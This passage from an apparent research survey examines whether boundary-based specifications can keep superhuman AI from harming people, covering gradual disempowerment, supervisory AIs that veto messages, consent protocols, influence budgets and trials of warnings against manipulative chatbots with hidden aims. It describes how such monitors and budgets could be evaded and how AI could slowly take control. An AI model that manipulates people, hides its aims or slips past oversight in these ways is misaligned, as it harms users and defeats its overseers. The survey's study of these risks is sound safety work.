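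The real-world test used 837,989 conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Over the year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At all three updates with enough data, the trend turned downward when a new version arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety pointed downward, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and aren't certain what caused the drops. The findings justify a randomised trial but aren't yet strong enough to conclude that lock-in is under way.

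### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI systems invest for them. Even if AI workers did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers would push those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects a few people to become very powerful, which he considers a serious danger but a different one from all humans losing power.

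Kulveit replies that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so this answer depends even more on the state. Another reply adds that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit also compares future owners to the British king. The UK's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has hardly any say in how the government spends it. Another participant objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The objection seems historically right, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's narrower point that a title can outlast the control it once carried.

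Voters are in a weaker position than owners. They may keep every formal right while politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. This could help a great deal, but only if governments that no longer needed their citizens still listened to the AIs representing them.

Davidson's most persuasive objection is that truthful, superhumanly capable AI assistants would warn the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies that they were about to lose control. There would be few enough of these leaders to agree on a response. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

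Those who replied doubt that advice would be enough. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. An AI that works for a government may serve the institution more than its leader. Some leaders might understand the warning and still accept an eventual takeover by their AI in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power for themselves. Davidson, trying to build the best case against his own view, adds that companies might sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, until the few people who want the truth can't persuade the rest. He finds this more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely.

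An honest adviser can also weaken the people it helps. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk. In the model, each time a person follows the AI's advice, later advice influences them more. The model measures a person's power by what they could still guarantee no matter what the adviser said. That power can shrink even while good advice improves their life.

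Some losses of direct control may be worth accepting. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a better-motivated AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI systems directly. But this defence, like the one about warnings, assumes an AI that represents people's interests or at least tells them the truth. A boundary specification requires neither, so it would allow an AI to understand where the handover was leading and say nothing.

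Davidson would also postpone most work on the problem, because a gradual change gives people time to study it and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions the pace, arguing that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. An interruption would give people longer to react. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would damage the institutions people need for a response. In the 5% illustration, people who change their minds after five years have to take back about 23% of their decisions. After 45 years the figure is 90%, and hardly anyone still working would have made those decisions before.

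## Changing where the boundary lies and what may pass

When a boundary specification misses a harm, one response is to patch the specification. The patches closest to the original idea still specify what an AI may not cross, without defining what makes people's lives go well. Some of these move the boundary, some change what may pass through it, and others add up small effects over months or across a whole society. Patches that measure welfare or power directly give up more of the original idea.

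### Normal limits for the senses

davidad's test already counts an input as a crossing if it falls outside the range that a person's senses normally handle. To turn this into a rule, somebody has to set the range. For loudness this is fairly easy, because doctors know roughly what damages hearing. For speech, the range would have to come from what people already say to one another, so ordinary advertising would pass, along with nearly every trick that salespeople have used.

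The range could also cover patterns of messages. Before the data-centre campaign, no resident of the town had received a month of messages from a tireless correspondent who chose every fact for her. A rule about patterns might count the campaign as abnormal even though each message was ordinary. But once millions of people have talked with AI every day for a few years, such a month will be normal, and the campaign would fall within the range if the model of normal life were updated. The designers could freeze the model at some date, but the AI would then treat every later form of communication as suspect.

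Unprecedented inputs can also be good for people. The first sounds a deaf child hears through an implant are unlike anything her brain has received, and lessons from a teacher better than any human would be unprecedented too. A strict limit on such inputs would forbid both unless it included exceptions.

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* says engineers already protect machines by controlling their inputs. They define which messages a machine can receive, strip out information it doesn't need, and check whether each input resembles the ones it was trained on. Another participant replies that the membrane here belongs to a human. Nobody can redesign a person's ears to accept only approved messages, so the AI would have to do the filtering for her.

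### Forbidding the AI to speak

A total ban on communication removes the need to tell good messages from bad ones. In davidad's version, supervisory AIs of about human ability would run in a sealed environment and examine every action that an autonomous superhuman system proposed. They could reject any action they could interpret as a message with any real meaning.

Recognising a message should be much easier than recognising manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies. Their agreement scores were only 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When a language model did the same task, its agreement with the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11.

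The ban would stop the month of messages to the town, the sales talk about the loan and the six months of friendly conversation that taught a man to like games. But an AI can also steer people without words, for instance by raising the price of water so that they use less, or by deciding which products go at eye level. If the supervisors count prices as messages, the AI can't run a shop or a waterworks, but if they don't, it can use prices to influence people. A superhuman system might also find signals that affect people but look meaningless to a supervisor with human-level ability.

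How much is lost by keeping an AI silent depends on its job. A system that designs a water-treatment plant loses little, and in davidad's architecture a program already checks the AI's plans instead of a person. For an assistant or a tutor, the ban removes the whole product. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites earlier research in which conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and their scepticism about science. A silent AI couldn't have either effect, and it also couldn't warn a family about a gas leak, tell a player that his own risk of addiction is 40 in 100, or ask a patient for permission to operate.

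davidad meant the ban only for autonomous superhuman systems, so weaker chatbots could go on talking. But chatbots already beat elite debaters at written persuasion, so somebody would have to decide whether being superhuman at one thing is enough. He also mentions a narrower option, a criterion for deception proposed by a writer called Mariven. To apply it, the AI would have to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad says is "certainly not 100% scientifically accurate". And it would still allow three true facts about a loan unless leaving out the total counts as deception.

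### Boundaries around groups and resources

The town with the empty aquifer needs a different remedy, because the harm to it didn't depend on persuasion. If the aquifer, or the community that depends on it, had its own boundary, draining the aquifer could count as a crossing, and somebody would have standing to object.

Several people in the discussion of Lakin's post suggest redrawing the boundaries. One argues that a family, a friendship, a company or a city acts as a shared being with a "meta-membrane" around its members. An AI would give weight to all these membranes, but most of the weight would go to individual people. Another suggests that a person's boundary extends over the things he cares about and the things his survival depends on. That would protect Steve, whose enemy secretly hurts minds he would care about. But it would also give Steve grounds to complain if his adult daughter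 moved abroad.

Critch preferred boundaries to preferences largely because outsiders can often see where a boundary is. A membrane around a community or a piece of property is harder to see. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* argues that people have to choose such boundaries, and that they vary wildly with culture, custom and local law. The commenter sees this as an advantage because developers could build an AI to respect whatever boundaries the law already protects. But that AI would have the same gaps as the law. If the law lets each farmer in the valley pump freely from his own well, the AI would not protect the aquifer.

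Ostrom's work suggests that a good boundary around a commons would define both the resource and the group entitled to use it, and would let most users help change the rules. The long-lived arrangements she studied usually had these features. The rule inside the boundary also matters a great deal, as the lake with ten fishing systems shows. A fixed quota of 10 units each fails after one bad winter. If each system may instead take 2% of the current stock, it still gets 10 units when there are 500 fish. At 480 fish it gets 9.6, so the ten systems take 96 units in total, which is less than the stock grows, and the stock begins to recover.

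An AI can follow this quota without knowing anything about its owner's values. But somebody has to count the fish and decide what happens when an eleventh company arrives. That decision favours either the newcomer, if the ten give up part of their shares, or the ten, if the newcomer gets nothing.

Claims will also overlap. The farmers, the town, a nature reserve and a city downstream may all have boundaries that include the same water. If 12 groups each had a veto over new projects, and each independently objected to one project in ten, only 28% of projects would get past all of them. Removing some vetoes would let more projects through, but someone would then have to rank the groups.

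A sceptic in the thread thinks this difficulty is general, because any precise definition of a membrane will probably either leave easy ways to hurt the person inside or cover so much that people constantly cross one another's membranes. In the second case, a theory of implied consent, rather than the membrane, would determine which crossings are acceptable. This seems too pessimistic about property, where a landlord, a tenant and a city can all have rights over one flat without constant conflict. But that works because laws and contracts specify who may decide what, so an AI would need to know those as well as the flat's physical boundaries.

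### Protocols for opening a boundary

Davidad couldn't fill in the mathematics of the consent protocols, but he credits Critch with an idea for them called a "boundary protocol", a procedure that would make cooperation between agents safe if both followed it. He considers it strictly better than his own use of boundaries, if it can be made to work.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) sets out a partial version for robots that pass tasks to one another. Each consent becomes a record with six entries: who consented, the kinds of action allowed, the places or body parts covered, the start and end times, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on. The last entry is "no" unless the person says otherwise.

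A score from 0 to 1 then estimates how far an action has drifted from what the person agreed to. In Haklidir's example, a patient has agreed to "daily care", and three hours later a chain of three robots is about to give her a pill. The score combines four numbers, each also between 0 and 1:

0.4 × 0.6 (hard to undo) + 0.2 × 0.375 (time since consent) + 0.2 × 0.6 (length of the chain) + 0.2 × 0.3 (vagueness) = 0.495

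The limit is 0.45, so the robot has to ask her again. Moving her pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do that without asking again. The robot must ask before any action that nobody can undo, such as a surgical cut, whatever the score.

The protocol would stop a household robot that takes "keep the house tidy" as permission to throw away someone's things. But the weights and the limit are only illustrations, and small changes matter. If the patient had agreed one hour earlier instead of three, the score for the same pill would be 0.445 and the robot would pass that test. (It would still fail another check, because "daily care" didn't list medicine.)

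An AI agent may carry out hundreds of small steps for one request, and a person who has to approve them all will soon stop reading. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs that minimize approval requests, but argues that consent can't stay fixed while the work changes. It also raises the problem of bystanders, who may be affected by the agent's actions without ever having dealt with it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) adds that ordinary consent depends on an identifiable responsible party and a meaningful way to withdraw, which are hard to provide when many companies each run part of a system.

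Some protections don't need a complete theory. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and a waiting period of similar length could apply before an AI acts on any consent it helped obtain. Based on the British persuasion experiments, a month's wait might remove more than half the effect of a single persuasive conversation, provided the AI stayed silent in the meantime. The wait would do much less to weaken a wish that the AI had spent six months creating, and it would be dangerous for a patient who needs an operation tonight.

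The right to withdraw helps mainly while the damage is still reversible. Haklidir notes that European data-protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time. The borrower could use such a right to leave her seven-year loan, but a patient can't use it to get back an organ the surgeon has removed. Being able to cancel also didn't help the man with the game, because he chose to renew.

### A budget for total influence

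A limit on each message or each time step lets small effects build up. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety assessments focus too much on vivid disasters and identifiable incidents, and should also track harms that accumulate through daily use. The natural fix is to limit the AI's total influence on a person.

Kanwal and Tran propose a mathematical form for this budget. Let D(t) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. The AI must satisfy two conditions:

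- The sum of D(t) over the whole period is no more than a budget *B*.
- D(t) is never more than a fixed limit at any single time.

The paper describes the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far a person may be from the baseline. This makes it better at catching slow persuasion. Suppose an AI moves a woman's support for some policy by one point a week on a 100-point scale. A speed limit of five points a week would never stop it, but a limit of five points from the baseline would stop it after five weeks.

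The sum counts a lasting change again in every period. If the AI moves her by five points in the first week of a year and she stays there, the total is 5 × 52 = 260. The same change in the last week adds only 5. An AI trying to influence an election could therefore save nearly all its influence for the final days, when it matters most.

The distance also compares averages. Suppose an AI flips a coin to decide whether to move her ten points towards the policy or ten points away from it. Her expected position stays the same, so D(t) is 0, although the AI changes her views whichever way the coin lands. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the averages would be a simple fix, at least in theory. Critch's formula failed to count the adviser with the coin for a different reason.

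Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they don't specify the budget, the limits or how to measure distance. They also concede that a baseline without the AI works badly when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. An AI that helped the man stop gambling his savings on a game might use up its budget faster than one that left him alone.

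Nobody yet knows how quickly influence builds up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that persuasive effects fade substantially within months, but leaves open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound them. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's view by 10 points and 40% of the effect survives each month. If the effects simply add up, monthly conversations would eventually keep that person about 17 points from where they began, measured just after each conversation, and weekly ones about 50 points. The real figures are probably lower, since people who already agree have less room to move, but the example shows why a budget has to account for the number of conversations as well as the effect of each one.

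Other AIs can defeat the budget. If ten assistants each stay within their own limit but push her in the same direction, together they may move her ten times as far as one assistant's limit allows. A shared budget would prevent this, but the companies would need a common record of how much each assistant had changed her mind. They can't observe her preferences directly, so they would have to infer them from what she says and does. That would take a lot of surveillance, which is hard to justify for a rule meant to protect her mind.

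### Thresholds for a whole society

Some researchers set limits for society as a whole rather than for individuals. *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) borrows the idea from the planetary boundaries of environmental science, such as limits on climate change and freshwater use. It defines a Silicon Boundary as a threshold beyond which the social instability that AI and related technologies contribute to outweighs their benefits. Crossing one might set off changes that society can't reverse.

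According to the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* page, the first version of the framework has 45 boundaries in nine categories. These boundaries cover all four kinds of harm that a rule against violating individual people's boundaries would miss.

| Harm | Category | Example from the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Political stability | Micro-targeted manipulation |
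| Damage to shared resources | Environmental sustainability | Water consumption of data centres |
| Damage that people agree to | Physical and mental health | Addictive design and compulsive use |
| Slow structural change | Rights, consent and human dignity | Loss of meaningful human agency in important decisions |

The last category also includes AI that society can no longer switch off or recall, for example because it runs on a network with no single point of control. This is similar to the danger that people will hand over essential systems and lose the ability to take them back.

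The framework doesn't yet have any thresholds. Climate policy can use a figure such as 1.5 degrees of warming, but Thomä and Caldecott print question marks where the equivalent figure for silicon would go, beside possible measures such as screen time and computing power. They say the science is not settled, and that the effects depend on how people use computing power as well as how much they use. A single cap on computing would be too crude, because it might make sense to limit personal consumption while expanding the use of AI in healthcare.

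The thresholds can also move. The Oxford group expects regulation, training and strong institutions to increase the amount of AI a society can absorb, and the loss of safeguards to reduce it. This is plausible, and it gives governments a useful option besides slowing AI down. But an AI needs to know the current threshold to obey it. If public tolerance counts towards resilience, an AI could also appear to raise the threshold by persuading people to put up with more.

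Suppose a society decided that people must keep at least half of the decisions they make today. In the example where they hand over 5% of the remainder each year, the rule would first block a handover in the fourteenth year. A hospital could not automate its staff rotas that year, though its neighbours had done so freely in year three. The state could perhaps auction the remaining permissions or reserve them for the most valuable uses. Either way, a public authority would decide, and the AI would only follow its instructions.

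The framework is mainly a tool for investors, companies and governments, and it may work well as one. An investor can use it to ask whether a company makes society more or less able to cope with AI, which doesn't require an exact threshold. As a specification for a machine, though, it is very different from a membrane, because the definition of a Silicon Boundary already compares benefits with harms, and people disagree about both.

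### Helping people resist

All these patches restrict the AI. A commenter under Lakin's post also wants technology to strengthen people's own boundaries. Another participant thinks that in most everyday cases, a person who finds someone distracting should learn to be less distractible. Otherwise, he suggests, people could claim any boundary they liked and use it to make demands on everyone else. Several trials in 2026 tested whether warnings can strengthen people in this way.

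Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, published in September. Some participants first read a short warning that developers can prompt language models to persuade, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and some people also learned which side it would take.

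The warnings, which were a few sentences long, reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%. The reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference. People's trust in AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the same warnings also make people resist an AI that tells them something true and important.

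A warning's effect seems to depend on its content. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that a campaign had instructed to persuade them. Without a label, the chatbot moved them by 12.6 points. A prominent "AI-generated" label did not reduce the effect (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

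Based on this result, a developer could set a boundary rule that an AI may persuade people only after showing them its instructions. This would expose the assistant that secretly earns a commission on loans, if the company reports the instructions honestly. But half the effect remained when people knew what the chatbot was trying to do. In the prosecutor example, the judge also fully knew the prosecutor's aims, and the prosecutor still doubled the number of convictions.

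The trial in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October, went further by marking manipulation during the conversation. It had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice. From then on, tags named the kind of pressure in each manipulative reply, and these participants could open a reply to see the exact phrase and the aim behind it. A summary styled like a nutrition label covered the whole conversation.

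Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. This is the largest effect in these trials, but the interface took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, in which the chatbot recorded the tactic and the aim before writing each reply. A real interface would have only the text and would need to identify the tactics itself, and the language model that tried this did little better than chance.

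A tool that does work from the text had a smaller but still useful effect. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser companion that monitors a conversation and warns the user when it detects tricks such as flattery or favouring a brand. Immediate warnings reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Explaining the tricks in advance had no significant effect, and making people write a response to each warning didn't clearly help. With only 150 people in five groups, the study could have missed moderate benefits. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply themselves, so the warnings apparently helped people resist steering they didn't report noticing.

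Flattery may be harder to resist. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering AI. A banner saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it a little less. It didn't reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. People felt just as understood with the banner, and flattery may work through that feeling. A warned person can discount an AI's political argument because it is about the world, but it is harder to discount an AI that seems to be on their side.

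Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people could get used to a disclosure they see often, and *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested live risk warnings with chatbot users, recommends limiting redundant ones. The *DISARM* study cautions that a protective interface may become a "protective honeypot", reassuring people enough that they keep talking to a manipulative AI when they would be safer leaving.

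## Adding goals, resource floors and measures of harm

Message limits, quotas and influence budgets all restrict what an AI may do. Other patches add something for it to track, such as how much clean water people have, how much worse off its actions leave them, or how many options they still have. davidad expected to need some of these additions, at least for food, water and clean air.

### A floor under every citizen

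A goal such as "everyone in the valley has clean water" is constructive, because it describes something people must have instead of something the AI must avoid. It handles the aquifer case well, since the AI would check all the consequences of its irrigation plan, find the town without water in year twelve and reject the plan. The goal also covers some omissions. An AI that stopped maintaining the waterworks would violate the goal without crossing anybody's boundary.

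davidad combined such floors with boundaries in his idea for a night-watchman AI. The name comes from political theory, where a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Each citizen gets two marks, neither of them above zero: *b* for violations of the citizen's boundary, and *r* for any shortfall from a basic level of natural resources. The AI's score is the lowest mark that anybody has:

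score = min over all citizens *i* of min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

The table applies this to three citizens and shows the lower of each person's two marks.

| Situation | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injures Chloe | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Someone injures all three | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Someone injures only Chloe, slightly worse | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Ben is short of water | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
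| The AI takes water from Ana's tank for Ben | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The score is −5 whether someone injures Chloe alone or all three citizens, so once Chloe is hurt, the AI has no reason to protect Ana and Ben from the same injury. It would even accept injuries to both of them to make Chloe's slightly milder. Breaking ties by the next-worst mark would give the AI a reason to protect Ana and Ben, but the AI would still accept that trade. A large population makes the problem worse because, among several billion people, someone is nearly always suffering a terrible attack. If the AI can't prevent that attack, preventing milder ones doesn't improve the score.

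The last row would bother Nozick, who popularised the night-watchman state, because the AI crosses Ana's boundary to raise the lowest mark from −2 to −1. The formula also puts thirst and trespass on the same scale, so somebody had to decide that Ben's thirst is worse than Ana's loss.

Nothing above the floor affects the score. As long as they have enough water and other basic resources, the score is 0 for the residents whose minds the AI changed about the data centre, the man who lost his savings to a game, and the citizens who no longer have any say in who runs the waterworks.

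### A night watchman with more duties

Neyman (2025) independently arrived at a similar plan in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A leading country or coalition would build a superhuman AI to keep the peace between states. The AI would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might overpower it. Ordinary police would still handle one-off murders. In this version, no single victim can determine the score, but individuals get less protection than davidad wanted.

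Neyman also wants the AI to stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, and to prevent permanent lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power. He wants it to forbid underhanded bargaining as well. In one example, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Drawing a picture crosses nobody's boundary, so a boundary rule would allow both the picture and the threat.

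Words like "underhanded" need interpreting. Neyman suggests that a group of people could settle disputes, or that the AI could simulate such a group and follow its conclusions. This arrangement is closer to a constitutional court than to a membrane, although keeping the peace may well require it.

A commenter on the proposal thinks two dangers would remain. One is gradual disempowerment, though enforced peace might reduce the pressure on states to automate. The other is propaganda, for example if one country used a superintelligence to disrupt another's culture. The night watchman could suppress this, but it would first have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, and a slightly wrong rule might itself cause lock-in.

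Another commenter asks what happens when negotiations fail. Critch had hoped that boundaries would supply a fallback. If the night watchman bans war, countries on Earth could fall back on their present property rights. But space has no owners yet, so existing boundaries don't determine what anyone gets there without an agreement. The same is true of a fishery that nobody has divided up.

### Measuring harm against a default

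Instead of listing resources, designers could have the AI measure harm directly. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm an action causes by comparing what happened with what would have happened under some default action:

harm = Σ over *y*\* of P(*y*\* | *a*, *y*) × max(0, U(*y*\*) − U(*y*))

Here *a* is the action the AI took and *y* is its outcome. The sum covers every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have had, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Taking the maximum with 0 means cases where the person is better off than under the default action can't cancel out cases where they are worse off.

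Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. For 100 patients, the results are:

| Treatment | Survive | Die | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 20 | 10 |

An AI that counted only survivors would be indifferent between the treatments. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm per patient is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the expected benefit, where λ sets how strongly the AI avoids harm. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an AI with any positive λ prefers Treatment 1, as doctors do.

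An AI can avoid harm and still be useful. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials, Richens and colleagues found that a somewhat lower dose than the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit by only 2%. Risk aversion isn't a good substitute for harm aversion. In another example, an AI that manages Alice's investment can add a guaranteed $10 to her return. A risk-averse AI never adds the $10, and if it is averse enough, it reduces or cancels her investment because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them.

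The formula helps with consented harm because it counts harm whether or not the person consented. Suppose that, compared with not being offered a habit-forming game, 98 players are each 1 point better off and two are each 30 points worse off. The average net benefit is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 points and the average harm is 0.60, so an AI with λ above about 0.63 would withhold the game. But the 98 players who would have enjoyed it lose out, and somebody has to choose λ and decide how many points to assign to losing one's savings.

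### Who chooses the default?

The answer also depends on the default action. The man who paid €399 to have his hearing aid repaired suffered no harm from the AI if the default is to refuse the repair, but €359 of harm if the default is to repair it at the market price of €40. The formula does not specify which comparison is fair, and the disagreement about exploitation was entirely about that choice.

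Richens and colleagues say they don't have a general method for choosing the default. They argue that claims about harm always involve a comparison, usually one supplied by context. A bystander who doesn't treat a dying patient causes no harm if the default is to leave treatment to others, but a doctor who does the same causes harm because a doctor's default is to follow the clinical guidelines. This is reasonable, but it builds the doctor's duties into the default. Similarly, an AI that stops maintaining the power grid causes a catastrophe if its designers made maintenance the default, and no harm if they didn't.

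Sometimes an action makes no difference to the outcome because someone else would have done the same thing. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob loses them either way. To count the theft as harm, Richens and colleagues ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs and Eve had still behaved as she actually did. Eve stole nothing, so Bob would still have his clubs.

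This could improve on davidad's test in two of the hardest cases. When ten fleets empty a lake, each can say that the other nine would have taken its share. But if we hold the other nine catches fixed, a fleet's share would still be in the lake had it not fished, so its catch counts as harm. Likewise, a company that automates a bank's loans can no longer excuse itself by saying a competitor would have got the contract.

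But the method also condemns some actions that seem right. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots Bob first. The causal diagram is the same as for a theft that prevents a worse one, but Richens and colleagues think we should let Eve's behaviour change in this case, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. So somebody has to tell the AI which comparison is morally relevant in each case.

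### Adding up harm to a group

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects to using "no treatment" as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. The expanded 2026 version compares an outcome with every alternative action the doctor had, and counts harm only if the result is worse than some normal level of well-being. Treatment 1 then no longer looks harmless. It causes harm in 16 of 100 cases, since 20 patients die and 16 of them would have survived with Treatment 2. Treatment 2 causes harm in 20 cases, so Treatment 1 is still less harmful.

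Beckers and colleagues are mainly interested in harm to many people. Adding up each person's harm can give unreasonable answers. For example, we would object more strongly to a policy that harmed 1,000 people from one poor community than to one that harmed 1,000 people chosen at random, even though the total harm is the same. They therefore add a penalty if the average harm to any group on a list exceeds the population average by more than a set amount.

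Suppose a valley has 100,000 people, and an empty aquifer causes one unit of harm to each of the 1,000 people in its poorest town. The average harm is 1 in the town and 0.01 across the valley. If the limit on a group's average harm is 0.5, the town exceeds it and the penalty applies. If the penalty is large enough, the AI will choose almost any plan that spares the town. But somebody has to put the town on the list of groups beforehand and set both the limit and the penalty. A list of familiar groups could easily miss people who share only their wells.

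Beckers and colleagues also let the AI overweight or underweight probabilities, to match how people react to risk. People often treat a tiny familiar risk, such as a fatal accident on a short drive, as zero, and exaggerate a frightening new one. This weighting explains people's judgements quite well, but it is dangerous for an AI to follow. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death from smoke, about five will die. An AI that rounds each person's risk down to zero counts no harm, which is the mistake Parfit warned about with the thousand torturers.

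### Removing the motive to change people

The harm measures need a fixed U, but an AI that persuades people may change what they judge to be good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, 2022) try to remove the AI's reason for doing so. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a goal for and easy to manipulate on purpose, as people's political beliefs are. Designers calculate the AI's reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action, so the AI gains nothing by changing it.

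In their small experiment, an AI tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, whom the AI could push into the river. An ordinary AI pushes the person and collects 10 points. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the AI gets no credit for a path it opened by pushing, so it takes the long one.

In the three-fact loan example, the borrower's beliefs would count as delicate. The sales AI would be rewarded as if she believed what she would have believed without its sales talk, so leaving out the total cost would no longer increase its reward. A maths tutor couldn't be rewarded this way, because its job is to change what the student believes.

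If the person falls into the river by accident, the AI does take the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible because the AI didn't create the situation on purpose. But the case resembles the bad trade that exploits somebody else's advertisement, which davidad's test also allows.

Removing the motive doesn't remove side effects either. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. Their tastes still changed because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call the method safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do damage. This makes it poorly suited to preventing slow structural change, which consists largely of side effects that nobody wanted.

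### Which of a person's preferences should count?

If a person's preferences change, an AI that serves them needs a way to choose between the old ones and the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores -100 points by Bob's original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. An AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each moment, therefore gets a positive total from the third exposure on.

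They examined eight ways to decide which preferences count.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It gains by making Bob easier to satisfy |
| Preferences at the end | Any influence is fine if Bob approves afterwards |
| Preferences at the start | It may stop Bob from ever changing his mind |
| Preferences Bob would have had without the AI | It can't help him improve on them, and some unwanted influence remains |
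| Present preferences, provided they change only as they would have without the AI | Often it can do little except nothing |
| Preferences for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the AI may still push Bob away from it |
| Every set Bob could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Often only inaction passes |

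Following a person's first preferences can even change that person for the worse. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight approaches either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples involve only one person and a few possible states of mind, so they prove that each approach can fail but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences change. Real designers would know less, which makes the failures more worrying. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. A checker would therefore need to know something about the kind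 of change, as well as the scores before and after it.

The last approach in the table is the most interesting patch because it doesn't ban all influence. It allows influence that a person would welcome both by her current standards and by any she could acquire, as a student might welcome a maths lesson. But this gives every possible version of a person a veto, including versions that only manipulation could produce. If some possible version of Bob prefers conspiracies, the AI may not be allowed to show him an accurate correction.

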